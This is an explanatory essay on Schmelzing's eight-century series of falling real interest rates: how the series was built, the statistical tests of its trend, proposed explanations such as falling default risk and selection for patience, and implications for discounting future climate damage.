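# Eight centuries of falling real interest rates and their use in discounting the future

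## How can anyone know the real interest rate of 1311, and what did Schmelzing find?

Real interest rates in the advanced economies have drifted downward since the late Middle Ages, by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points a century. This is the main finding of Paul Schmelzing's *Eight centuries of global real interest rates, R-G, and the ‘suprasecular’ decline*, a working paper the Bank of England published in January 2020. Schmelzing, an economic historian now at Boston College, reconstructed yearly rates from 1311 to 2018 using archives, printed documents and older scholarship. His data cover 78% of advanced-economy output over the period. Growth theorists had long counted the absence of any trend in real interest rates among their standard facts, as the Angry Bear blog post *A Longgg Time Series of Safe Real Interest Rates* points out.

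### Interest, discounting and the Ramsey rule

The nominal interest rate is the yearly rate that a loan contract states or a bond's price implies. A lender who earns 5% while prices rise by 2%, as expected, can buy about 3% more at the end of the year. That 3% is the real rate, which is the nominal rate minus expected inflation. Economists measure small changes in rates in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A fall of 1.6 basis points a year adds up to 1.6 percentage points over a century.

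Interest rates also determine what future money is worth today. At 5%, £100 grows to £105 in a year, so £105 due next year is worth £100 now. The present value of a sum F due in t years, at a discount rate r, is F/(1 + r)^t. A million pounds due in a hundred years is worth about £7,600 today at 5%, £52,000 at 3% and £370,000 at 1%. Lowering the rate from 5% to 1% raises the present value by only about 4% over one year, but almost fiftyfold over a hundred.

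Why lenders should want a positive real rate at all is a question that economists usually answer with the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real rate, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The Greek letter ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount welfare because it comes later. σ (sigma) measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value to people as they grow richer, and so how strongly they wish to smooth their consumption over time. People who expect to be richer have less use for an extra pound later than for one now, so they will put off spending it only if someone pays them to. With ρ at 1%, σ at 1.5 and g at 2%, the rule gives a real rate of 4%. It also implies that faster growth should go with higher rates. In Schmelzing's data, rates fell over the same centuries in which growth sped up, so either ρ or σ must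 have fallen a good deal, or something outside the rule lowered rates.

### How Schmelzing built the series

A series this long must use long-term loans to governments, because no other kind of public borrowing is old enough. *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2022), a follow-up paper with refined data, traces such debt to a Venetian decree of 1262. Governments began to issue short-term bills regularly only toward the end of the nineteenth century, and the US Treasury auctioned its first in December 1929. The series starts in 1311, the first year for which records of both voluntary long-term loans and usable prices survive.

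The sample consists of eight countries that enter at different dates. The economics blogger JP Koning, in *Eight Centuries of Interest Rates*, lists the entry dates in the 2020 paper as 1310 for Italy and the United Kingdom, 1326 for Germany, 1387 for France, 1400 for the Netherlands, 1418 for Spain, 1786 for the United States and 1881 for Japan. Until 1326, the "global" rate is therefore an average of rates on Italian and English loans.

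Much of the evidence comes from registries that nineteenth-century scholars printed from medieval and early modern documents. Schmelzing used the *Regesta Imperii*, for example, which covers more than 145,000 documents from the court and administration of the Holy Roman Emperors. For England he went through the state papers of the Tudors and Stuarts. He told the magazine *Financial History* (2022) that he went to the archives for sources nobody had printed, and that these supplied about half of the remaining data points. Monasteries were big lenders and kept good books, and Schmelzing calls them the institutional investors of their day in Carroll Capital's *Playing a Long Game* (2026), a profile from his university. The refined data set holds 16,479 nominal rates, an average of 4.1 per country and year up to 1850.

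Some of these loans are marketable debts, such as the annuities that a city sold to many buyers on standard terms. The rest are personal loans that a ruler negotiated with a single banker, nobleman or religious order. Koning mentions two of these personal loans. In 1342, Simon van Halen, the regent of Flanders, lent Edward III of England money at 35% a year for his war on France, and in 1459 the Duke of Milan borrowed from the Medici bank at 15.4%.

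Schmelzing excluded loans that were not made at market rates. Forced loans are the largest such group, and Rogoff and colleagues count 339 of them between 1311 and 1944. Their most common rate is 0%, as in 1361, when the Holy Roman Emperor ordered German cities to lend to him without interest. Schmelzing also excluded loans from Jewish communities, because rulers often used the threat of expulsion to get low rates. He left out loans serviced in chickens, wheat or jewellery because their exact rates cannot be determined, and loans of less than two years because they would mix short-term rates into a long-term series. The remaining loans ran for 13.2 years on average up to 1830, with no strong trend, so a change in loan length cannot explain the fall in rates.

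The next step is to remove inflation. Schmelzing relied mainly on price indices by the economic historian Robert Allen, who calculated the cost of the goods a worker would buy in a year in the major cities. These were bread, linen, soap, candles and fuel, with butter and beer in England and olive oil and wine in northern Italy. Allen expressed the prices in silver. Rulers often debased their coins by putting less silver in them, so prices in coin could jump even when the goods cost no more silver than before.

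A made-up case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that Cologne sells an annuity in 1450 at 8%, and that prices changed by +4, +2, −1, +3, 0, +5 and +1% in the seven years before, counting back from 1449 to 1443. Nobody surveyed medieval lenders on the inflation they expected, so Rogoff and colleagues infer it from those seven years, with weights of 33, 23, 16, 11, 8, 6 and 3%. The recent past counts most:

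(0.33 × 4) + (0.23 × 2) − (0.16 × 1) + (0.11 × 3) + (0.08 × 0) + (0.06 × 5) + (0.03 × 1) = 2.28

The real rate is 8 − 2.28, or 5.72%. In his 2020 paper, Schmelzing had instead subtracted the inflation that actually occurred, and his later update uses inflation in the year of the loan. With that method, if a bad harvest raised Cologne's prices by 6% in 1450, the same annuity would be recorded at a real rate of 2%. The series therefore varies widely from year to year. The public files, which DataHub's *Eight Centuries of Global Real Interest Rates* repackages, include a seven-year average centred on each year, which is better to read than the single-year figures.

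The last step is to weight each country's rate by its share of the group's GDP in that year. If Italy produced 60% of the total and paid 8%, while England produced 40% and paid 12%, the combined rate would be 9.6%.

### What the series looks like

The range of 0.6 to 1.6 basis points a year comes from measuring the decline for different kinds of debt. The high end is the headline series, the GDP-weighted rate on all the sovereign loans together. The low end comes from private borrowers. *Global real rates, 1311–2018*, Schmelzing's summary for the Bank of England's staff blog, describes German mortgage contracts that go back to the thirteenth century, were secured by land or houses, and were exempt from the usury laws. Their real rates fell by 0.6 basis points a year and were well below what governments paid until about 1650, which suggests that lenders considered governments the greater risk.

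Schmelzing also built a "safe" series that follows the leading borrower of each era, ending with British government bonds and US Treasuries. It contains no default on principal in seven centuries. *The 'suprasecular' stagnation*, a 2018 column based on an earlier version of the data, reports that this rate averaged over 9% in the fifteenth century, just over 6% in the sixteenth, 1.87% in the twentieth and 1.36% after 2000. The headline series includes kings who defaulted, so it could have fallen simply because kings stopped defaulting. The safe series and the mortgages remove much of that risk, and they still decline.

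The exact slope is less certain than the decimals suggest. A draft from October 2019 put the top of the range at 1.8, and Rogoff and colleagues get just over 1.7 for 1318 to 2022. The 2018 column gives 2.8, but there Schmelzing measured from the all-time peak of 18% in 1379, which makes the fall look steeper. The fall was also uneven. Schmelzing identifies two long periods of higher rates, roughly 1320 to 1480 and 1520 to 1650, which together cover about 290 of the 707 years. The first included the Hundred Years' War and a Europe-wide shortage of gold and silver, and the second included a series of state and bank defaults.

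### R−G and the quarrel with Piketty

Finance ministries closely watch R−G, the real interest rate minus the economy's growth rate. If a government borrows to pay its interest, its debt grows at the rate R while the economy grows at G. With R at 5% and G at 1%, a debt equal to one year's output becomes about 104% of output a year later. With R at 1% and G at 5%, it shrinks to about 96%.

The period averages from Rogoff and colleagues, in percent a year, show roughly how far the gap has moved. The last column is the first minus the second.

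| Period | Real interest rate | Growth of total output | R−G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1318–1500 | 11.17 | 0.14 | 11.03 |
| 1500–1800 | 5.87 | 0.48 | 5.39 |
| 1800–1914 | 3.67 | 2.08 | 1.59 |
| 1914–2021 | 1.14 | 2.99 | −1.85 |

The gap is smaller when R is the interest rate on German mortgages. It has averaged just under 2.5% over the past five hundred years and has shrunk by about 1 basis point a year.

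Schmelzing used this result to dispute the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2014 that inequality tends to grow because the return on wealth is higher than the rate of economic growth. Piketty's argument depends on that return not falling much over the long run. Schmelzing replied that the loans in his data represent a substantial share of all wealth other than human skills and that their return has fallen for centuries, so the historical record does not support the "virtual stability" Piketty claimed for the return on wealth.

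The comparison with Piketty is the weakest part of the paper. Piketty's return covers everything the rich own, including land and businesses, and Schmelzing conceded on the Bank's blog that the R in his R−G is not that general return on wealth. He tried to address this in his *Appendix to Staff Working Paper No. 845* (2020) by collecting old profit rates. Danzig merchants made about 13% a year in the late fifteenth century, and German merchants at the fairs of Regensburg and Vienna about 20.6% in the early 1400s. British business capital earned between 9 and 20% from the late eighteenth century to the 1850s, and listed American companies 12.1% between 1950 and 1995. Schmelzing calls the early evidence anecdotal, but concludes from it that business returns cannot have risen over the long run.

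They probably did not. But Piketty's argument requires only stability, and profits in the low teens in both 1480 and 1980 look more stable than the bond series, even if higher inflation reduced the modern figure more in real terms. The mix of assets matters too. Schmelzing considers an extreme case in which businesses made up 5% of wealth in 1500 and make up 50% today. Suppose businesses earned a real 13% at both dates, and everything else earned 9% then and 1% now. The average return falls from 9.2% to 7%, a drop of about two points, compared with eight for lenders. The return on land, the main asset of the Middle Ages, is also unknown, and Rogoff and colleagues caution that it need not have moved with the rates that governments paid. The decline in lending rates is therefore much better established than any decline in Piketty's r.

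### Secular stagnation

The paper also challenges the idea of secular stagnation, whose best-known advocate is the former US Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers. On this view, rich countries have aged, save too much and invest too little, which has led to lasting slow growth and very low real rates in recent decades. Schmelzing objects to the time frame, arguing that rates since the 1980s have been returning to a centuries-old downward trend and that their high level around 1980 was the anomaly.

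Schmelzing claims too much in his 2020 paper when he calls talk of secular stagnation "entirely misleading", and his own figures suggest a more modest conclusion. In his 2018 column he put the fall in real rates since the 1980s peak at 13.2 basis points a year, or about 4.6 percentage points over 35 years. The long-run trend of 1.6 basis points a year accounts for roughly 0.6 of those points. The rest is the descent from an unusual peak, and the trend can't explain why rates rose so high or why they fell again. Schmelzing shows that real rates have fallen faster before, by 24 basis points a year in the second half of the seventeenth century and by 33 in the two decades after the Congress of Vienna. These precedents make the recent fall less exceptional, but they don't rule out ageing and weak investment as causes, and Rogoff and colleagues explicitly leave room for such causes in recent decades.

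The economist Willem Buiter objected that secular stagnation is a theory about the "neutral" rate, the one at which an economy runs at full capacity with steady inflation, and that even a safe bond yield from 1450 may differ from that rate. Schmelzing accepts that nobody can measure a medieval neutral rate directly, but answers that a smoothed series of rates on tradable, voluntary debts should come close to it. He adds that when Òscar Jordà, Sanjay Singh and Alan Taylor estimated a neutral rate from his data, it also fell.

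### Objections to the data

Gaps are the most obvious problem. For years with no surviving loan, Schmelzing drew a straight line between the nearest years that have one. Rogoff and colleagues list the worst stretches for nominal rates: the UK before 1650, the Netherlands from 1330 to 1470, France from 1375 to 1450 and Spain from 1670 to 1785. Since the earliest years contain only Italy and England, and the English figures are thin, the first points of the "global" series depend heavily on a few Italian cities. Schmelzing advises against drawing conclusions from short-term swings in the early data but considers it sound from decade to decade. Drawing a straight line between two actual observations has little effect on a slope over seven centuries, and the follow-up paper's main statistical results hold without the first two hundred years of data.

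The personal loans to rulers are more troubling. Up to 1800 the refined series gives them and marketable debt equal weight, whatever the sums involved. After that they largely disappear because rulers had stopped borrowing in this way. Losing a kind of loan that once cost Edward III 35% could lower the average rate even if no lender changed his terms. Rogoff and colleagues reply that equal weights do not badly distort individual years, judging by the loans whose size they know, but this addresses the weighting more than the disappearance of the loans. The series that do not mix the two kinds of debt are more reassuring. Rates decline in the 2020 paper's 454 personal loans when Schmelzing plots them alone, and they also decline in the German mortgages.

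Borders are another difficulty. "Italy" before the Napoleonic Wars means mostly Venice, Florence, Genoa and Siena, and "Germany" means many principalities that borrowed separately. Within a country every region counts equally, so a loan in Gascony has the same weight as one in Paris. Rogoff and colleagues follow the common practice of economic historians here, and they find much the same behaviour when they give all eight countries equal weight. A reader of Schmelzing's blog post asked how a definition of advanced economies could omit China and India, which were larger at the start of the period. The series covers neither country, so "global" overstates its scope.

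Past inflation is a poor guide to what a lender expected in any one year. Over centuries the errors should largely cancel, unless lenders were wrong in the same direction for generations. Rogoff and colleagues report similar results with other ways of estimating expectations. A smaller doubt is that borrowers mostly owed gold coins, while the price indices are in silver. Rogoff and colleagues compared silver prices with prices in local currency and found no meaningful difference in the long run, but this check does not cover changes in the value of gold against silver.

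Some economic historians have doubted whether old interest rates were market prices. Peter Temin and Hans-Joachim Voth argued in 2005 that legal ceilings on interest in eighteenth-century Britain led merchant banks to ration credit rather than charge more for it. Robert Allen, whose baskets underlie the price data, judged in 2009 that British rates were too heavily regulated to reveal the demand for capital. To test this, Schmelzing computed a GDP-weighted legal ceiling for sovereign loans. Between 1365 and 1875 the ceiling fell by 1.9 basis points a year, and actual nominal rates fell by 2.1. Such similar declines could mean that the ceilings pushed rates down. However, actual rates exceeded the ceiling by almost a full percentage point on average, and stayed just below it only for limited periods, chiefly from the 1720s to the 1770s. This fits better with lawmakers following the market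 than with the market following the law.

Schmelzing grants that lenders in a crisis sometimes refused to lend at any rate. From 1561 Thomas Gresham, the English Crown's agent in Antwerp, could not borrow there at any rate, and a refused loan leaves no interest rate on record. If such refusals were more common in the early centuries, true rates then were higher than the recorded ones, and the decline since has been steeper than the series shows.

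## Does the decline hold up, and what could explain it?

Interest rates can drift downward for centuries by chance. If every shock were permanent, wars and plagues would push the rate up and down at random, and after 700 years it could end far below its starting point with no lasting force behind the fall. Economists call such a series a random walk and say that it has a unit root. In a trend-stationary series, shocks fade and the rate keeps returning to a fixed trend line. The best guess for the distant future is roughly today's rate if the series has a unit root, but the trend line's value at that date if it is trend-stationary.

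### Do shocks to interest rates fade?

Rogoff and colleagues published the main test in the *American Economic Review* in 2024. The idea is easiest to see in an equation for d, the gap between the actual rate and its trend line in a given year:

d(this year) = φ × d(last year) + new shock

If φ (phi) is 1, a rate two points above the line stays there until another shock moves it. This case is called a unit root. If φ is 0.73, the value Rogoff and colleagues use to simulate the global series, the two-point gap shrinks to 1.5 points after one year, 1.1 after two and 0.8 after three. Half of the gap disappears in a little over two years, which is called its half-life.

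The test removes the trend and measures how strongly the rate tends to fall after it has been high and rise after it has been low. The stronger this tendency, the more negative the test statistic. A random walk would give a value below −3.48 only 1% of the time, and the global series gives −6.2. All eight countries also pass the 1% threshold, though the United States does so narrowly.

Rogoff and colleagues also compared forecasts from the trend with forecasts that assumed no change, and the trend was more accurate only at longer horizons. One year ahead, its squared errors were about three times as large as those of the no-change forecasts. The two methods were about equally accurate at three years, and the trend's errors were 41% smaller at ten years.

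The half-life of the global rate was about a year and a half before 1557 and between two and two and a half years from then until 1913. It rose to nearly seven years from 1914 to 1980, then fell to just under two. Most country estimates are between one and three years.

These figures may overstate how quickly lenders changed their terms. Food prices in early modern Europe jumped after bad harvests and then fell, so part of the quick recovery may reflect grain prices. The years after 2008 also fit poorly with a half-life of two years, which would leave only about 3% of a gap from trend after ten years. Rogoff and colleagues acknowledge that real rates were still visibly below trend in 2022.

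### Why earlier studies found a unit root

Economists working with 150 years of data or less had almost always failed to rule out a unit root. To find out whether short samples were to blame, Rogoff and colleagues generated 5,000 artificial series that return to trend by construction. The test correctly rejected a unit root practically every time with 705 years of data, 88% of the time with 75 years and 63% with 50.

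A success rate of 88% is too high to explain decades of nearly uniform failure. The period a sample covers probably matters as much as its length. Most earlier samples came from the twentieth century, when gaps took much longer to close, and a slow recovery is hard to tell from none. The simulation assumed the faster recovery seen over the full seven centuries. Rogoff and colleagues reran Andrew Rose's 1988 study on American data from 1892 to 1970 and from 1901 to 1950, and could not rule out a unit root in any of 16 variations.

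Earlier work had also relied mostly on short-term rates, which central banks control. In a VoxEU column in late 2022, Rogoff and his co-authors conceded that they could not rule out a unit root in short-term rates either, at least over short periods. They then assembled quarterly series going back to about 1800 for Britain and 1831 for the United States, and found in *Rethinking Short-Term Real Interest Rates and Term Spreads Using Very Long-Run Data* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2024) that short-term rates return to a trend as well. In 2025 slides on the same work, they estimated the half-life of deviations from trend in the United States at 0.6 years before 1914 and 2.1 years since.

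### Did the trend ever break?

A single trend line could also miss a lasting change in the level or slope of real rates. One test checks the whole record for such breaks without assuming when they occurred. It finds none in seven of Rogoff and colleagues' eleven series, including both global averages and the United States. It finds breaks in the series for Italy, France, Britain and Spain, but only Spain has one after 1980.

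Rogoff and colleagues also tested for breaks at dates chosen in advance, with less clear results. The dates were the Black Death (1349), the defaults of 1557, the founding of the Bank of England (1694), the outbreak of the First World War (1914) and the turn in inflation and interest rates around 1981. The GDP-weighted global rate shows breaks in 1349, 1557 and 1981. Their abstract highlights only the first two, although the statistical evidence is stronger for 1981 than for 1557. The 1981 break disappears when they use only data from 1870 on. Their 2022 column reported the opposite pattern, with the break appearing in a couple of series over the last 150 years but vanishing over longer periods. A lasting change around 1981 therefore remains possible.

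In 1557 and 1558 France, Spain and the States General of the Netherlands all defaulted. The Fuggers of Augsburg, by far the largest bank of the time, nearly failed. By 1563 they had written off more than 620,000 florins on Dutch and Spanish loans, about 11% of their balance sheet. Schmelzing told Carroll Capital in 2026 that this was "when the clear trendline came into existence". If he is right, about 465 years of data support the trend, rather than 700.

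### Growth moved the wrong way

The Ramsey rule links higher real rates to faster growth. The table compares the rule with the period averages from Rogoff and colleagues, in percent a year. Growth per person is output growth minus population growth. The last column shows the value of ρ, or time discounting, at which the rule would match the observed rate if σ were 1.

| Period | Real rate | Output growth | Population growth | Growth per person | Implied ρ |
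|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1318–1500 | 11.17 | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.31 | 10.9 |
| 1500–1800 | 5.87 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 5.7 |
| 1800–1914 | 3.67 | 2.08 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 2.6 |
| 1914–2021 | 1.14 | 2.99 | 0.81 | 2.18 | −1.0 |

Real interest rates fell while growth rose. For ρ to explain this, it would have had to drop from almost 11% to below zero, and a higher σ would make the final value even more negative. A negative ρ means that people care more about welfare later than about the same welfare now, which is hard to believe. Something other than patience must have held down the rates governments paid in the last century.

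Rogoff and colleagues estimate a correlation of −0.45 between the slow movements of real rates and those of output growth, and almost the same for population growth. They call the link strong and statistically significant, but the interval excludes zero only at a lenient 67% level. The 90% interval for output growth runs from −0.85 to +0.10. The estimates are imprecise because seven centuries contain few independent swings that last a hundred years or more. The data are evidence against a strong positive link between growth and rates, but they do not establish a negative one.

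### Falling default risk

A lender to a medieval city wanted compensation for waiting, for the risk of losing the money and for the trouble of selling the claim if he needed cash. Only the payment for waiting is the riskless rate. If the other two payments shrank, governments could borrow more cheaply even if the riskless rate did not change.

A fall in default risk could explain the decline. Rogoff and colleagues note that rulers debased their coins less often over time, which suggests that they became more reliable debtors generally. The twentieth century complicates this explanation, because Germany inflated away its debt from the First World War, and both Germany and Japan partly defaulted after the Second World War.

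The strongest evidence that falling default risk doesn't explain the whole decline is that rates on safer assets fell too. The decline in Schmelzing's "safe" series is only suggestive, because a bond that never defaulted may still have paid a premium to lenders who feared it would. The German mortgages are a better check. If they carried about the same small risk throughout, their decline of 0.6 points per century came from the riskless rate, and the rest of the headline decline of 1.6 points came from shrinking premiums on government debt.

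Returns on land suggest that the riskless rate accounts for a larger share of the decline. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2023) cites estimates by the economic historian Gregory Clark that the real return on English land fell from around 10% in the thirteenth century to 1–2% today, or more than one point per century. Clark argues that the risk of losing land to expropriation was low and stable in England throughout, so falling risk can't explain the decline.

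The gap between long-term and short-term rates also casts doubt on the idea that falling default risk explains the decline. Long-term lenders are more exposed to a future default or burst of inflation, so the gap should have narrowed as governments became safer. In the British data, which start in 1753, Rogoff and colleagues find that it has widened, even though inflation became less volatile. They suggest that investors may have come to fear other kinds of default, or that short-term debt was never the safest asset, but they do not settle the question.

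### More liquid markets

Government bonds are far easier to sell now than in 1400, and buyers accept lower yields on assets they can sell quickly. Rogoff and colleagues consider this an important contributor to the decline, but some medieval markets were surprisingly active. In 1434, Venetians traded government debt with a face value of over 28% of the city's GDP. In Lübeck between 1284 and 1700, people bought 3.4 to 6.8% of the houses in a given year, compared with 5.4% of single-family homes in the United States in 2003–2018.

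The personal loans to rulers are also a problem for this explanation. Lenders seldom traded these loans, so better markets can explain little of the fall in their rates, yet Stefanski and Trew note that these rates fell about as fast as the others.

### More patient people

Stefanski and Trew argue that natural selection made people more patient, which would have lowered the riskless rate itself. Their mechanism requires that people differ in patience, that children take after their parents, and that patient people have more surviving children. In their model, each household divides its income between consumption, capital and raising children. Parents care about their children's future welfare, so children are partly a form of saving, and the households that value the future most have the most children.

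The model measures patience by β (beta), the weight a person gives to welfare one generation, or 25 years, ahead. Each family line grows in proportion to its β, and the interest factor over a generation is roughly one divided by the average β. Suppose half the population has a β of 0.1 and half has 0.2. The average is 0.15, which corresponds to an interest rate of 7.9% a year. One generation later the patient families make up two thirds of the population, and the rate is 7.4%. After three generations they make up eight ninths and the rate is 6.9%, although no family has become more patient.

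Stefanski and Trew took today's spread of patience from Danish experiments and a global survey, and worked back to the population of 1300 that would have produced it. In their basic model, the interest rate falls by nine percentage points by 2000, compared with nearly eleven in Schmelzing's data. If everyone is equally patient, it falls by less than two. Adding faster modern growth to the basic model cuts the predicted fall to just over six points. Selection accounts for between 53% and 116% of the actual decline, depending on the version of the model and how they measure it. In the published version, Stefanski and Trew (2024) call selection alone "the key" to the decline.

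Some outside evidence is consistent with the model. English wills from 1585 to 1638 show that richer men left more surviving children, and investment in Britain rose as a share of output over the seven centuries, as expected if people grew more patient. But the direct link between patience and children looks weak. In German survey data that Stefanski and Trew analyse, one more point on a patience scale from 0 to 10 goes with only 0.01 to 0.03 more children. In the model, if two family lines start at the same size and one has twice the β, that line has twice as many members after one generation. Self-reported patience isn't a direct measure of β, and modern families may differ from medieval ones, but the effect in the survey is still far smaller than the model requires.

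Stefanski and Trew also assume that children inherit their parents' patience exactly. They show that random errors in inheritance would speed up selection, because unusually patient children would have more descendants. Selection would slow down if children tended to be closer to average patience than their parents, but Stefanski and Trew leave that case to future research.

A bigger problem is that greater patience should lower the return on every asset. Stefanski and Trew matched the model's return in 2000 to the return on equities, 6.3% a year, and then compared only the size of the fall with the bond data. The scattered profit rates Schmelzing collected show little sign of a comparable fall in business returns. Patience may well have contributed to the decline in interest rates, but the business returns and the negative ρ after 1914 make it hard to attribute a large share to it.

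Longer lives might also make people save more. However, life expectancy was flat until the nineteenth century, and in the model its later rise explains less than half a percentage point of the decline.

### Rising inequality

Rich people tend to save a larger share of their income, so a more unequal society may have more savings to lend, which would also lower the riskless rate. Rogoff and colleagues see a plausible link from about 1450 to 1914, when inequality rose in these economies while rates fell, but a less consistent one before and after. Nobody has yet estimated how much of the seven-century decline could come from inequality, so this is the least developed of the four explanations.

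### Explanations for the fall since 1980

Most economists who study falling rates try to explain only the last four decades. They point to ageing populations, slower growth and strong worldwide demand for safe assets. Ageing and slower growth would lower the riskless rate, while demand for safe assets mainly lowers the yield on government bonds relative to yields on other assets. One study that Rogoff and colleagues cite attributes much, if not all, of the lasting fall since the 1980s to demographics.

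None of this can explain the long decline, because population and output growth rose for most of the period. But explanations that fail for 1400–1900 may still be right for 1980–2020, because growth and real rates did move together in recent decades. Rogoff and colleagues also accept that a modern break may be too recent to show up in a 700-year series.

### Have real rates turned permanently negative?

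Schmelzing suggested in his 2020 paper that real rates could soon become permanently negative. The arithmetic of the trend supports this. The average rate from 1318 to 2021 is 6.16%, and a line through that average falling 1.7 basis points a year would be near 0.2% in 2022 and reach zero in the early 2030s.

Market real rates have risen since. Inflation-linked bonds make payments that rise with prices, so their yields are real rates and don't have to be estimated from past inflation. According to the VoxEU column, the yield on ten-year American inflation-linked bonds averaged over 2% in 2003–2007 and close to zero in 2012–2021, with a low below zero. By late 2022, both the ten-year and thirty-year yields had risen above 1.5%. The asset manager State Street has since described real rates as at two-decade highs and expects them to rise further.

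This fits the view of Rogoff and colleagues better than it fits the 2020 paper, since they argued in 2022 that the sharp fall in rates after the financial crisis would prove temporary. NBER's *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective* lists four earlier periods of low rates that they identified, in 1311–1353, 1483–1541, 1732–1810 and 1937–1985, all of which ended abruptly. But yields have also risen well above the 0.2% line and stayed there for longer than a two-year half-life would suggest. The comparison is rough, because the line describes eight countries and relies on past inflation. A few years above the line can't refute a trend measured in centuries, but they do count against the 2020 paper's suggestion that real rates could soon become permanently negative.

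The linear decline cannot continue indefinitely. Two more centuries at the same slope would take the average real rate to about −3%. Rogoff and colleagues think real rates will more likely level off toward some lower limit, positive or negative, but they see no sign of this yet.

Schmelzing more recently told Carroll Capital that rates have been more volatile over the last hundred years or so, and that the period since 1914 may resemble the one before 1557, when lenders regarded private assets as safer than government debt. State Street similarly attributes the recent rise in real rates to US Treasuries losing some of their special status. If investors are losing faith in governments, a rising default premium could push bond yields up for a long time even while the riskless rate keeps falling.

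## Should falling rates change how we discount the future, or when a philanthropist gives?

Whether the long decline in interest rates should affect decisions today depends on where the discount rate comes from. Governments use a social discount rate to compare the future costs and benefits of public projects and rules with present ones, and economists derive it in two ways.

### Market rates and ethical rates

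The market-based approach takes the discount rate from what people earn by lending or investing. If safe bonds pay a real 2%, a government shouldn't spend £100 on a project that returns £101 next year, because repaying £100 of its debt would save it £102. The ethical approach uses the Ramsey rule but sets ρ, the discount on later welfare, by moral argument about how much weight future people deserve. Many philosophers and economists put ρ at or near zero, since a person's date of birth doesn't affect how much their suffering matters. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government set ρ at 0.1%, which gave a discount rate of 1.4%.

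Ethical discount rates are usually lower than market-based ones. *The Rising Cost of Climate Change* (Bauer and Rudebusch, 2021) cites a survey of experts who put the difference at about two percentage points.

Schmelzing's series is relevant only to the market-based approach. The fall in the interest rate lenders require, from 11% to 1%, is no reason to care more about people in 2226. Falling interest rates could indirectly lower an ethical discount rate if they signalled slower future growth, but growth sped up over the seven centuries.

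### What a falling rate does to distant damage

Suppose that pollution today will cause $1 million of damage in 200 years, and that the discount rate is now 2%, with continuous compounding. If the rate stays at 2%, the damage counts for about $18,300 today. If the rate falls by 0.6 basis points a year, the low end of Schmelzing's range, it ends at 0.8% and the damage counts for $60,800. Stern's constant 1.4% would give the same value. If the rate falls by 1.6 basis points a year, reaches zero after 125 years and stays there, the damage counts for $286,500.

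If the rate could fall below zero instead of stopping there, the last figure would be $449,000. Damage 250 years away would count in full, and later damage would count for more than its actual amount.

The choice of slope matters even more. A government discounting a future loss that is certain needs the riskless rate, which probably fell more slowly than the headline series because the default premium in that series also shrank. German mortgages suggest a fall of 0.6 percentage points a century, and English land suggests more than one. A fall of exactly one point a century would value the damage at $135,300.

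Investors do not clearly expect such a decline. In June 2026, British inflation-linked government bonds yielded 1.7% over ten years, 2.2% over twenty and thirty, and 2.0% over forty, according to Bank of England data in Freeman and Groom's (2026) report for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. Other influences on long-term yields could hide a small downward trend, but a government that builds one into its discount rate is adding its own forecast to the market's.

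### The older argument for declining rates

Economists had a case for using lower rates for the distant future long before Schmelzing published his data. Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that uncertainty about future interest rates is enough to justify them, even if nobody expects rates to fall.

Suppose the rate will be either 1% or 5% forever, with equal odds. A million dollars due in 100 years is then worth either $368,000 or $6,700 today, which averages $187,000. A constant rate of 1.7% gives the same value, although the average of the two rates is 3%. Over 400 years the matching rate is only 1.2%, because at 5% almost nothing remains of the million and the 1% case supplies practically the whole average. Economists call this matching rate the certainty-equivalent rate. In slightly simplified notation, Bauer and Rudebusch define it as

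y(n) = −(1/n) × ln E[exp(−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ))]

Here r₁ to rₙ are the uncertain rates in each of the next n years, and E stands for the average over all the paths they might take. If the rates are normally distributed, the formula reduces to

y(n) = average expected rate − Var(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/(2n)

The last term is the reduction due to uncertainty. It depends on the variance of the sum of the yearly rates, and so on how long shocks last. The effects of permanent shocks accumulate because a rate that drifts low stays low, whereas if shocks fade, high and low years largely cancel.

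Whether rates follow a random walk or return to a trend makes a large difference to the certainty-equivalent rate. A random walk with typical yearly shocks of 0.2 percentage points lowers that rate by about 0.67 points over 100 years and by four times as much over 200. If instead the rate typically strays 2 points from its trend, but half of any gap disappears within two years, the reduction is a little over 0.1 points after 100 years and never exceeds 0.12. Even with the half-life of nearly seven years that Rogoff and colleagues estimated for 1914–1980, the reduction would be about 0.4 points.

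If real rates return to a trend as quickly as Rogoff and colleagues find, the argument from uncertainty becomes much weaker, but the trend is a separate reason for declining discount rates. This is an inference from the formula and their half-lives for real rates, though Freeman and Groom reached a similar result for consumption. They found that growth in British consumption since 1830 varies too little, and its ups and downs fade too fast, for the standard model to produce much of a decline in discount rates. Discount rates declined substantially only when they allowed for a possible lasting shift to slower growth.

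Something similar is possible for interest rates, because nobody knows whether the trend will continue. If the rate is equally likely to stay at 2% or to fall from 2% by 1.6 basis points a year until it reaches zero, the million dollars of damage in 200 years counts for $152,400 today. That corresponds to a constant rate of 0.94%. Weitzman's argument still applies because the uncertainty about the trend is lasting.

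### What bond markets imply for climate damage

Richard Newell and William Pizer applied Weitzman's idea to American bond yields in 2003, using a random walk and a model in which rates return to a fixed average. Bauer and Rudebusch objected to the fixed average because the level to which real rates return, which they call the equilibrium rate, seemed to have fallen since the 1990s. They estimated this rate with three models, each applied to one-year and ten-year American rates.

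| Model of the equilibrium rate | One-year rate, 1990 → 2019 (%) | Ten-year rate, 1990 → 2019 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts as a random walk | 1.9 → 0.7 | 3.1 → 1.3 |
| Shifts once, in 1991 | 2.8 → 0.5 | 3.9 → 1.9 |
| Weighted average of past rates | 2.8 → 1.3 | 3.9 → 2.4 |

Bauer and Rudebusch simulated 50,000 paths of the real rate over 400 years from each starting level, with a floor at zero, and calculated certainty-equivalent rates from them. They used these rates to discount the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, as estimated by two versions of William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. The present value of that damage, known as the social cost of carbon, at least doubled between 1990 and 2019. They concluded that market-based discount rates should be between 0.5% and 2%, close to the ethical rates.

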